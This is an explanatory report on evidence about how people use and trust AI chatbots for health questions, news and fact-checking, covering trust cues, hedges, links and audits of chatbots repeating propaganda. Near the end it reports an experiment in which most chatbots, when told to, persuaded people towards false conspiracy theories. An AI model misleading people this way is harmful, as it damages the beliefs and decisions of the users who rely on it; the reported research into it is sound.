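Many people consult a chatbot before deciding whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41%, or about 13% of all adults, said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to seek care.

*CARE-Bench* also cites a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. They gave it written descriptions of patients and checked how urgently it advised each patient to seek care. It recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to how researchers set up the test. The test also had no real patients,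 who might have added details, asked again or ignored the advice.

There is little evidence about what patients do after a chatbot answers them. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, found that studies of self-diagnosis mostly asked people what they intended to do. People were keen to use chatbots for self-diagnosis, but said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's.

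*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the largest medical trial among these studies, tested AI help for professionals. It covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. Researchers randomly gave some of the clinical officers who treat patients there an electronic record system with AI help, and gave others the same system without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial detected no harm from the AI, and any benefit was probably modest. The result can't be applied to people using a chatbot at home, because a trained clinician can recognise bad advice that a patient might follow.

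### Older models and laboratory tasks

None of these experiments used the models that companies released in autumn 2026. The car experiments and the ChatGPT results on narrow questions rely on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which were far weaker and made more mistakes. Some newer experiments also use weaker models. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on 30 users of a search engine for social science. The summaries did not significantly improve users' workload, satisfaction or confidence. However, only five of the ten summaries that the researchers checked beforehand were fully correct, and 30 people are too few to detect a small benefit.

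A better model gives people fewer wrong answers, which raises *a* in the break-even formula. It doesn't necessarily raise *c*, the share of errors people catch. They might check less as errors become rarer and harder to spot. Experiments that plant an error or use a summary with fixed wording, as Bink and colleagues and Xu, Dash and colleagues did, depend less on model quality and should stay relevant for longer.

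Current products also provide links, which the tool in the car experiments lacked. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that people can now use a chatbot and web search together, but argues that overreliance seems to persist.

Laboratory tasks also differ from everyday use in their topics and stakes. Most participants did not choose their topic, and someone buying a car with their own money would probably check more carefully than someone paid $4 to make five imaginary purchases. Spatharioti and colleagues expect higher stakes to change how much people overrely on AI, but not the differences between groups. Leung and Urminsky's results held when people picked a food they were curious about and when they took home the drink they chose, so at least the effect of wording doesn't depend on an artificial topic or an imaginary choice.

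The experiments comparing AI with search also provide little evidence about repeated use. Someone who asks a chatbot about cooking every day may learn where it goes wrong, because a bad recipe is obvious once it's cooked, but a wrong answer about a pension might go unnoticed for years. Bink and colleagues note that habits can also form quickly, citing research by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who had seen the strengths of a chat tool were more inclined to use it for later tasks.

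Browsing records can follow people for longer than experiments can. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used such records and found that people who used language models each explored more of the web. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which people with AI opened fewer pages for a single task, since people may spend the time they save on other subjects. Curious people may also be more likely to use AI.

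## Deciding how far to trust an answer

Readers who never check AI answers will sometimes act on an error, but checking every answer would use up the time AI saves. Ideally, their trust would match each answer's accuracy, so that they accept most correct answers quickly and look harder at doubtful ones. In experiments, though, people's trust often depends on things that have little to do with accuracy, such as whether an answer has links.

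### What people say, what they do and what the facts justify

Studies of trust measure different things:

- **Stated trust** is what people report. A survey may ask whether they trust chatbots, or an experiment may have them rate an answer as believable or accurate.
- **Reliance** is what people do with an answer. Researchers often count how many people give the same answer as the AI, then compare that with a group who had no AI, since some would have reached it anyway.
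- **Warranted trust** is trust that the answer's accuracy justifies. To measure it, researchers need to know which answers were right.

People may check an AI's sources less often than they say they do. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people used an AI search tool to answer medical questions. Participants said they had read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source.

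Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used two measures of warranted trust. Calibration is whether a person's confidence matches the share of answers that are right. To calculate the error, researchers sort answers into groups by how confident the person was:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and share correct)

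Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of 60 answers, 70% of which are right, and 50% confident in each of another 40, 50% of which are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, so their confidence is off by 12 percentage points on average.

Discrimination is how well a person can tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual score is the chance that they were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

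A person's confidence can be well calibrated even if they can't spot errors. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and its user is 80% confident in every answer, the calibration error is zero, but the user doesn't know which fifth of the answers to check. Published error rates can help with calibration, but to spot a particular error, the user needs information about the answer itself.

Steyvers and colleagues had 122 Americans read explanations that language models gave for their answers, then estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to each answer, a figure users don't normally see.

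| Model and questions | Discrimination by the model | Discrimination by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. The models are old, and the researchers chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Most participants also had no expertise in the subjects, though people often ask a chatbot for that very reason.

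### The same text with and without an AI label

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested what changes people's stated trust in an answer when its wording stays the same. In spring 2024 they showed 4,927 American adults nine answers collected from Google's AI summaries, on subjects from gun control to how often adults need vaccines. The sample roughly matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity.

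Li and Aral randomly assigned people to six groups of about 800. One group saw plain AI answers without links. Another saw the same text laid out like the boxed passages that Google showed before it introduced AI summaries, and was told that AI had not written it. The other four groups each saw the AI answers with one addition: links, coloured confidence highlighting, the percentage of users who had found the information helpful, or Google's explanation of how the technology works.

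Everyone rated how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and unbiased each answer was, from 1 to 7. The trust score is the average of these five ratings. They also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table shows how far the scores differed from those for the plain AI answers, in points on the seven-point scale.

| What people saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
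|---|---|---|
| The text as an ordinary search result | +0.04 (could be chance) | +0.14 |
| AI answer with links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with confidence highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with a helpfulness percentage | +0.02 (could be chance) | +0.02 (could be chance) |
| AI answer after Google's explanation | −0.01 (could be chance) | +0.01 (could be chance) |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, but their evidence for this is weak. The 0.04-point difference was statistically significant in their main analysis. But when they ran a stricter check, shuffling people between groups at random, a difference this large appeared by chance 27% of the time. The main analysis probably overstated the certainty because they treated 44,343 ratings as separate pieces of evidence, although each person had given nine. The difference in willingness to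 share passed the same check, as did the effects of links and highlighting.

Even the clear effects are small. Ratings in the group with links had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, so links raised trust by about 0.07 standard deviations.

People with a degree, those who had worked in technology and those who often used AI trusted the AI answers more than others did, and Republicans trusted them more than Democrats did. Links affected trust more among people without a degree and people outside the technology industry.

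The experiment provides less evidence about reliance. People who trusted an answer more spent slightly less time on its page, which Li and Aral suggest could mean they read less critically. But trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in time. Li and Aral also counted every click on a page, including clicks on the rating questions, so the totals don't show how many people opened a source.

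### Links that lead nowhere

Li and Aral made a second version of seven of the nine answers, each with one bad link. Five of these links were broken, and two led to irrelevant pages. Each person in the links group saw three of the seven answers with a bad link. Trust in those answers was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

The result is limited because only one link in each answer was bad. The estimate is also consistent with a fall of about 0.05 points, roughly half the increase from adding links.

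Li and Aral left the other two answers out of this comparison because Google's original versions were already flawed. The answer about fighting inflation included policies for fighting deflation and cited an article about deflation. The answer about vaccines gave 19 to 26 as the recommended age range for a tetanus booster every ten years, but the linked article gave a much wider range.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate the replies from 1 to 10. Some people saw replies without links, and others saw replies with one or five links. The links in each reply were either Google's top results for the text of the reply or irrelevant links picked at random from other participants' questions.

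Ding and colleagues report that people trusted replies with links more than replies without them, even when the links were random. People trusted replies with five links no more than replies with one. They trusted random links less than relevant ones, so at least some people noticed the difference. It was probably easier to notice than in Li and Aral's experiment, where bad links appeared alongside good ones.

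Participants could see a link's web address by holding the mouse over it. They did this for about 10% of replies with links (193 of 1,976) and gave those replies lower ratings. Ding and colleagues describe this as a decrease in trust when people checked, but participants chose whether to check. People who already doubted a reply may have been more likely to look at its links, so the experiment can't show that checking lowers trust.

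The ratings suggest that random links lose their advantage once someone checks them. Replies whose random links had been checked averaged 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for replies without links. A quick look at the address can expose a link to an unrelated site, but only reading the page shows whether it supports the claim.

### Why a warning can lower trust and improve decisions

Li and Aral added the coloured highlighting by hand, using green for statements with valid sources and orange for claims on which they had found conflicting evidence online. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. Orange alone lowered trust by 0.34 points more than both colours together. If each version appeared about half the time, the averages imply that orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point, while both colours together barely changed it.

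Li and Aral write that highlighting makes people less trusting whether it shows high or low confidence. However, nobody saw only green highlighting, which marks high confidence, so the experiment didn't test the effect of showing high confidence by itself. The claims highlighted in orange were disputed, so people may have been right to trust them less. We can't tell from their ratings, because the study didn't measure whether people became better at judging which claims were true.

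Kim and colleagues measured accuracy by giving 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and letting them use any source. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot and were right for four of the eight questions. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems").

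| | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made people less keen to use the system and more accurate. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which could be due to chance. The groups rated the system about equally trustworthy, so a survey question about trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

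Lower trust came with better decisions here because the AI was wrong half the time and people agreed with it far too often. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong, but almost anything that made people more cautious would have helped.

With a more accurate AI, random hedges could do harm. In the group that saw first-person hedges, a hedge raised the share of people who answered correctly by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%). It lowered the share by 3.0 points when the AI was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%). If *a* is again the share of AI answers that are right:

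change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × 8.4 − *a* × 3.0

| AI answers that are right | Change from a randomly placed hedge |
|---|---|
| 50% | +2.7 points |
| 74% | about 0 |
| 90% | −1.9 points |

The inputs are imprecise, so the break-even point could be well above or below 74%. Still, a chatbot that is usually right should hedge only when an answer is doubtful.

Steyvers and colleagues tested hedges that matched a model's confidence. They had 179 people rate answers containing "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", then kept only the ratings where the wording fitted the probability the model had assigned. In this simulation, people's confidence matched the models' accuracy better, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

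Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. These people could rely only on their own knowledge, and when they overruled the AI they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and those who saw first-person hedges did so for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Hedges improved accuracy in this experiment but not the other, probably because participants could act on a warning by looking elsewhere. The coloured warnings that Spatharioti and colleagues tested also worked by prompting people to ask again.

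Companies can't yet place such warnings precisely. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) explains that a model can estimate its average error rate well without being able to identify which answers are wrong. It cites research by Farquhar and colleagues in which a measure of model confidence scored 0.79 on average for how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. In one realistic scenario, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its error rate to 5% only by withholding more than half of its right answers, which would leave it answering fewer than 40 of every 100 questions.

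Companies also have a commercial reason to use links rather than hedges, since links raise trust and first-person hedges put people off. Li and Aral note that only search companies can run such experiments on real users, and these companies are unlikely to publish the results.

### Who the surveys count

In the 2026 Digital News Report, 20% of respondents trusted chatbots' answers about news, according to The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. The University of Oxford reports that 37% trusted news in general, the lowest share since the survey began measuring it in 2015. Both percentages include people who never use a chatbot for news. Among active users, 44% trust AI-generated news, according to The Decoder.

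The 20% and the 44% are compatible because few people are users. If the active users are the 10% who get news from chatbots each week, the share of everyone else who trusts chatbots on news is:

(20% − 10% × 44%) ÷ 90% ≈ 17%

Nearly four in five people who say they trust chatbots on news don't get news from them in a typical week. Their trust probably comes from using chatbots for other things, or from what they have heard.

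People who trust chatbots are more likely to use them, and users who were disappointed may have stopped, so the higher figure among users is not evidence that experience builds trust. Comparing the 44% with the 37% also doesn't establish that users trust chatbots more than the news. People who use chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely, so they may trust news in general more than other people do.

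The surveys show a gap in trust of 17 percentage points between news and chatbots, but Li and Aral found almost no difference when people rated identical text. These results measure different things, because survey respondents judge chatbots as a whole, including errors they remember or have heard about, while participants in the experiment judged a paragraph that usually looked reasonable. The experiment also covered only Americans, 85% of whom had used generative AI, and took place two years before the surveys. Low trust in chatbots in surveys is therefore weak evidence that people will be sceptical of the answer in front of them.

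### When an AI answer gets an outlet's story wrong

A link to a news outlet makes an AI answer seem more credible to people who trust that outlet. If the answer is wrong, they may blame the outlet, even if its story was accurate. In the EBU and BBC audit, Gemini relied on satire from Radio France, and a listener who saw that answer might reasonably have thought less of the broadcaster.

The two experiments on links, by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues, did not measure this harm, because they asked how far people trusted the answer, not the sites it linked to. To test for it directly, researchers would show people an answer that misreports a named outlet, tell some of them about the error, and then compare the two groups' trust in the outlet. They would also need a version in which the outlet had made the mistake, to see whether people can tell the outlet's errors from the answer's.

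Falling trust in news is not good evidence that generative AI is damaging trust. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets in the 2026 survey, but political and economic upheaval continued throughout the period. Chatbots also reach too few people to explain much of the change. Because 10% of people use them for news, trust among those users would have to fall by ten percentage points to lower the overall figure by one point. AI summaries in search results reach more people, so they could do more damage, but the survey figures can't isolate their effect.

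News outlets have good reason to worry about being blamed for errors in AI answers, because few readers open the link to see what the story said. Anyone who finds such an error should open the cited page before blaming the outlet.

### Which cues deserve weight

Several of the cues that raise trust are poor guides to accuracy:

- **Length.** Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.
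- **The number of links.** One link raised trust as much as five, and neither number shows what is on the pages.
- **Approval ratings.** Li and Aral made up the percentages of users who found an answer helpful. High ones (65% to 95%) produced trust scores 0.21 points above low ones (5% to 35%), a bigger difference than links made.
- **Agreement with one's own views.** Ding and colleagues found that people trusted replies to political questions more than other replies. They suspect that people had worded those questions to fit what they already believed.
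- **A familiar name.** The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that trust was concentrated in the big AI brands, with ChatGPT first. But a product can do well on one subject and badly on another.

An answer deserves far more trust when a passage on the linked page states the claim, provided the page is current and applies to the reader's situation. The same is true when a second source that did not copy the first confirms the claim. A product's record on similar questions helps set a starting level of trust, though it can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

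A hedge is worth acting on if it names the doubtful part, such as a date or a dose, because the reader then knows what to look up. A general "I'm not sure" is weaker evidence of a mistake, but checking takes little effort when the answer matters. The lack of a hedge is no reason to trust an answer, since models often sound certain when they are wrong. For example, a confident answer about tetanus boosters with five links the reader hasn't opened deserves less trust than a hesitant one whose only link leads to current advice from the reader's own health service.

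## Checking a doubtful claim with a chatbot

Many people who see a startling claim online now ask a chatbot whether it is true. On the social network X, they often do this by replying to a post and tagging Grok, the platform's chatbot, which posts its answer in the same thread for others to read. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted almost 1.7 million English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025.

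A chatbot can accept a false claim or reject a true one. Most audits measure only the first kind of mistake.

### The NPR and NewsGuard test

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites, tested chatbots on state propaganda. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. As Huo explains, they wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one worded as if the story were true ("why did this happen?"). They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

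NPR checked whether each chatbot answer opened accurately, whether it correctly analysed the claim or its source at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met one or two was "muddled", and one that met none was a complete failure. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the false story uncritically.

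Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). They failed to challenge the stories in 12 of 180 answers (7%), compared with 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%). The remaining 33 or so chatbot answers were muddled. In one, Meta AI falsely said the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The story came from a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

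The scoring was generous to search engines, because a page passed if it had one sound, relevant link, even if it also had bad ones a reader might click. But one of the four engines, Russia's Yandex, may have done worse on Russian propaganda. If Yandex produced half of the 18 failures, the other three engines failed on 10% of pages, close to the chatbots' 7%. With only 15 stories, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

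NPR collected 62 AI summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They debunked most of the stories but left a story unchallenged more often than pages of links did. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the 30 questions and mostly failed. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 and mostly succeeded, so the poor average is due more to Bing than to Google. Google objected that such searches are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

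### Why NewsGuard's own figure was 35%

A year earlier, NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Much of the difference between that 35% and NPR's 7% comes from the design of the tests rather than from improvement in the chatbots.

NewsGuard tests each chatbot with three kinds of prompt, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. An innocent prompt asks about the claim neutrally, a leading prompt assumes it is true, and a malign prompt comes from someone trying to produce propaganda. People checking a rumour don't write malign prompts. NewsGuard gave DW unpublished figures showing that chatbots gave wrong answers to about 16% of innocent and leading prompts. If that rate also applied in August 2025, and each kind made up a third of the prompts, chatbots must have failed on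 nearly three-quarters of the malign ones.

The claims NewsGuard tested were also newer. It tests claims in the month they are spreading, when few corrections exist, whereas some of NPR's stories were about seven months old.

A more recent NewsGuard audit is easier to compare with NPR's test because its main result leaves out malign prompts. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China claims.

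| Test | Prompts | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Neutral and leading | Never challenged the claim | 7% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Neutral and leading | Anything short of a debunk | about 25% |
| Lin and Blachez, in English | Neutral and leading | Gave false information | 24% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Neutral, leading and malign | Repeated the false claim | 35% |

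The results in the second and third rows are similar, although the claims and the chatbots differed. Someone who asks a mainstream chatbot about a piece of propaganda will probably get a clear, correct answer about three times in four, and seldom one that fully accepts the propaganda.

While the false-claim rate rose from 18% to 35%, the share of prompts that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). So the share of prompts that got a correct answer rose too, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts that chatbots answered, the share with false claims still rose, from 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%. NewsGuard blames web search, which exposed chatbots to unreliable pages. The share may also have risen because chatbots began answering hard questions they had previously avoided. In January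 2026, the false-claim rate was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which covered 11 chatbots and a new set of claims.

### Rumours that nobody has checked

Chatbots do better when a human has already fact-checked the claim. In *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, Morgan Wack and colleagues tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations. Of the 2,268 responses, 81% rejected the fabrication, 3% repeated it, and the other 16% would have left a reader unsure.

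When at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked a story, the models rejected it 93% of the time, compared with 76% for other stories. These averages imply that fact-checkers had covered only about three in ten of the fabrications. Fact-checks may explain only part of the gap, since fact-checkers tend to pick stories that are spreading widely, and journalists cover those too. But the models repeated specific wording from published corrections, which suggests that they had learned from them.

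In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a later audit, criticised that report for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The audit put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025, and only 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim.

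In that audit, 34 answers cited a Pravda site, almost all in reply to narrow questions about details mainstream outlets had never covered. The researchers argue that chatbots used these sites because little else was available, and that Russia had not successfully "groomed" the models by flooding the web. The risk to the reader is the same either way. The articles Liu and colleagues planted online also had the most influence on a subject nobody else had written about.

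Lin and Blachez found the same weakness with local news. In English and Mandarin combined, chatbots gave false information about Taiwan 35% of the time, compared with 20% for claims about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that news from Taiwan gets little international coverage, so many of the available pages come from Chinese state media.

### Grok's verdicts in public

In the six months after X built Grok into its platform, the most common message to the chatbot was "@grok is this true", according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on 54.5% of a sample of 100 posts that both had rated, and Perplexity agreed with them on 57.7%.

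Professional fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, because many political claims are partly true or depend on their wording, so this result doesn't mean that Grok was wrong about nearly half of the posts. The bots on X still did significantly worse than the fact-checkers. Versions of Grok that Renault and colleagues accessed through its developer interface came closer to the human rate.

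Comparing the two bots gives a minimum error rate. When both rated a post, one called it true and the other false 13.6% of the time. At least one of them must have been wrong in each of those cases, so at least 6.8% of all verdicts on the posts they both rated were wrong. The real figure is higher if the bots sometimes made the same mistake.

Breaking news is harder to check with a chatbot. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) covers about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and describes Grok giving inaccurate and conflicting verdicts. Indicator now runs a public tracker of the posts that attract the most requests to Grok. Its author advises against relying on a single Grok verdict about fast-moving news or pictures of conflict, but thinks many requests about a post are a useful sign that it may contain viral misinformation.

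Grok may also be replacing some human checking. X lets users write and rate corrections through a system called Community Notes. In the three months after Grok launched, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than expected from the earlier trend, according to an analysis by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou reported by Indicator. If chatbots depend on corrections written by people, this decline could leave them with less evidence.

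### When half the "false" verdicts are wrong

The tests by NPR, NewsGuard and Wack's team used only false claims, so a chatbot that called everything false would have had a perfect score. How far a reader can trust a "false" verdict also depends on how often the chatbot rejects true claims and on what share of the claims people check are false.

Suppose people check 1,000 claims, of which 10% are false, and the chatbot gets 10% of each kind wrong:

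| | Chatbot says "false" | Chatbot says "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false claims | 90 | 10 |
| 900 true claims | 90 | 810 |

The chatbot is right 90% of the time, yet half of its 180 "false" verdicts are wrong. Its "true" verdicts are much safer, with only 10 of 820 wrong. If *f* is the share of checked claims that are false and *e* is the error rate:

share of "false" verdicts that are right = *f*(1 − *e*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *f*)*e*]

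| Checked claims that are false | "False" verdicts that are right | "True" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% |

People mostly check claims that already seem doubtful, so the real share of false claims among those they check is probably above 10%, though it depends heavily on their source. A "false" verdict on a surprising story from a careful newspaper is worth double-checking, as is a "true" verdict on a miracle cure forwarded by a stranger.

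### How verdicts change what people believe

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments in which 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale, then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. The researchers built one left-leaning and one right-leaning chatbot on GPT-5.1. Each drew on outlets from its own side, plus fact-checking sites where possible, and opened with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". The 412 people in the first experiment used both chatbots, and the 293 in the second chose one.

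The table shows the average change in trust, with the first experiment before the slash and the second after it.

| Verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.93 / +1.09 | +0.45 / +0.27 |
| "False" | −0.96 / −1.02 | −0.78 / −0.85 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 / +0.19 | −0.49 / −0.66 |

People followed the chatbot's verdict whether or not it was right. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. People were somewhat less swayed when it called a false headline true. A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust too, although readers should take it to mean only that the chatbot found too little evidence.

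The first experiment's averages can be used to estimate when such a bot helps overall. If *a* is the share of verdicts that are right, and every verdict is either "True" or "False":

change in discernment = 1.71*a* − 1.41(1 − *a*)

In the experiments, the chatbots judged headlines correctly about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline. Discernment is how much more people trust true headlines than false ones. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time improves discernment by about 1.4 points, and only one that is right less than about 45% of the time reduces it. But an average gain doesn't help someone who gets a wrong verdict. The experiments also had no group that searched the web without a chatbot, so they don't show that chatbots work better than searching.

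A bot's politics made little difference. The clearest exception was that when a true headline went against people's politics, their trust in it rose less if the bot's politics also opposed theirs. When people could choose a bot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Renault and colleagues found a stronger partisan reaction in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks labelled as Grok's, but not to those labelled as Perplexity's. The two studies may differ because Grok has a political reputation that an unfamiliar research bot lacks.

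People who only read a bot's reply may be influenced too. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) showed 1,265 people comments on political statements. Beliefs moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale when one comment came from a chatbot, compared with 0.10 points when all of them came from other participants. The researchers had told the chatbot which statements were true, so the result doesn't apply to bots that aren't given this information.

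An early experiment was much less encouraging. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested fact-checks from ChatGPT in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023). ChatGPT identified 90% of false headlines but, as He and colleagues note, labelled only 15% of true ones as true. On average, its fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. DeVerna has since told PsyPost that the version they tested is outdated. The study still shows how a test that uses only false claims can make a poor checker look excellent.

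### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

A longer conversation can shift beliefs that people have held for years. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had believers in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief in it fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

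The chatbot in that study could draw on decades of evidence about well-known theories. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the same approach within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Among people who discussed their own theories about the events with the chatbot, belief in those theories fell about 7 points more on a 100-point scale than among people who discussed something unrelated with it, and about 6 points more than among people who read a list of the known facts.

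The chatbot relied less on facts when discussing the Trump shooting than it did with older theories, because so little was known about the attacker. It more often asked people what evidence would change their minds, or pointed out that an unanswered question is not proof of a plot. People came to doubt their theories about the shooting more, but their trust in the official explanation did not detectably increase, which may be reasonable when officials don't have much of an explanation yet.

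Chatbots can also persuade people to believe false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. More than nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows how belief changed, in points out of 100.

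| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 was the exception, as it mostly ignored the instruction to mislead and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. In the first experiment, people who heard the case for a theory rated the arguments as stronger and reported learning more new information than people who heard the case against it. Feeling that you have learned something is therefore a bad reason to believe a chatbot's verdict.

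A second conversation that corrected the first reversed the damage. One person began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour, rose to 99% after talking to standard GPT-4o, and dropped to 10% after the correction. Across the first experiment, such corrections left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. In daily life, however, nobody arranges a second conversation to correct what a chatbot has said.

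Ordinary chatbots are not instructed to promote conspiracy theories, though an operator could instruct one to. A more common danger may be a misleading case built from true statements. Even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Checking each fact is not enough if the facts don't support the conclusion.

### A procedure for checking a claim

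1. Ask neutrally. "Did Ukraine damage the monastery in Kyiv?" is better than "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?"
2. Ask for the evidence on both sides, who first made the claim, and how they could have known.
3. Open the most important source and look up who runs it.
4. Find a report by someone who did not rely on that source.

None of these studies tested the four steps together, and the evidence for some is stronger than for others.

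Neutral wording is an easy precaution, but it's uncertain how much it helps. Every chatbot in NPR's test rejected the false premise of the leading question about the monastery. But in a NewsGuard test of Mistral's chatbot, the error rate was about 10% for neutral prompts and far higher for adversarial ones, according to Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability*. The language of the question can also matter. The chatbots that Lin and Blachez tested repeated pro-China claims in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. When asked in English, Mistral's chatbot correctly rejected a story about millions of Taiwanese signing a petition against their president, but it confirmed the story in Mandarin, citing Chinese state media. Someone who reads two languages can ask in both.

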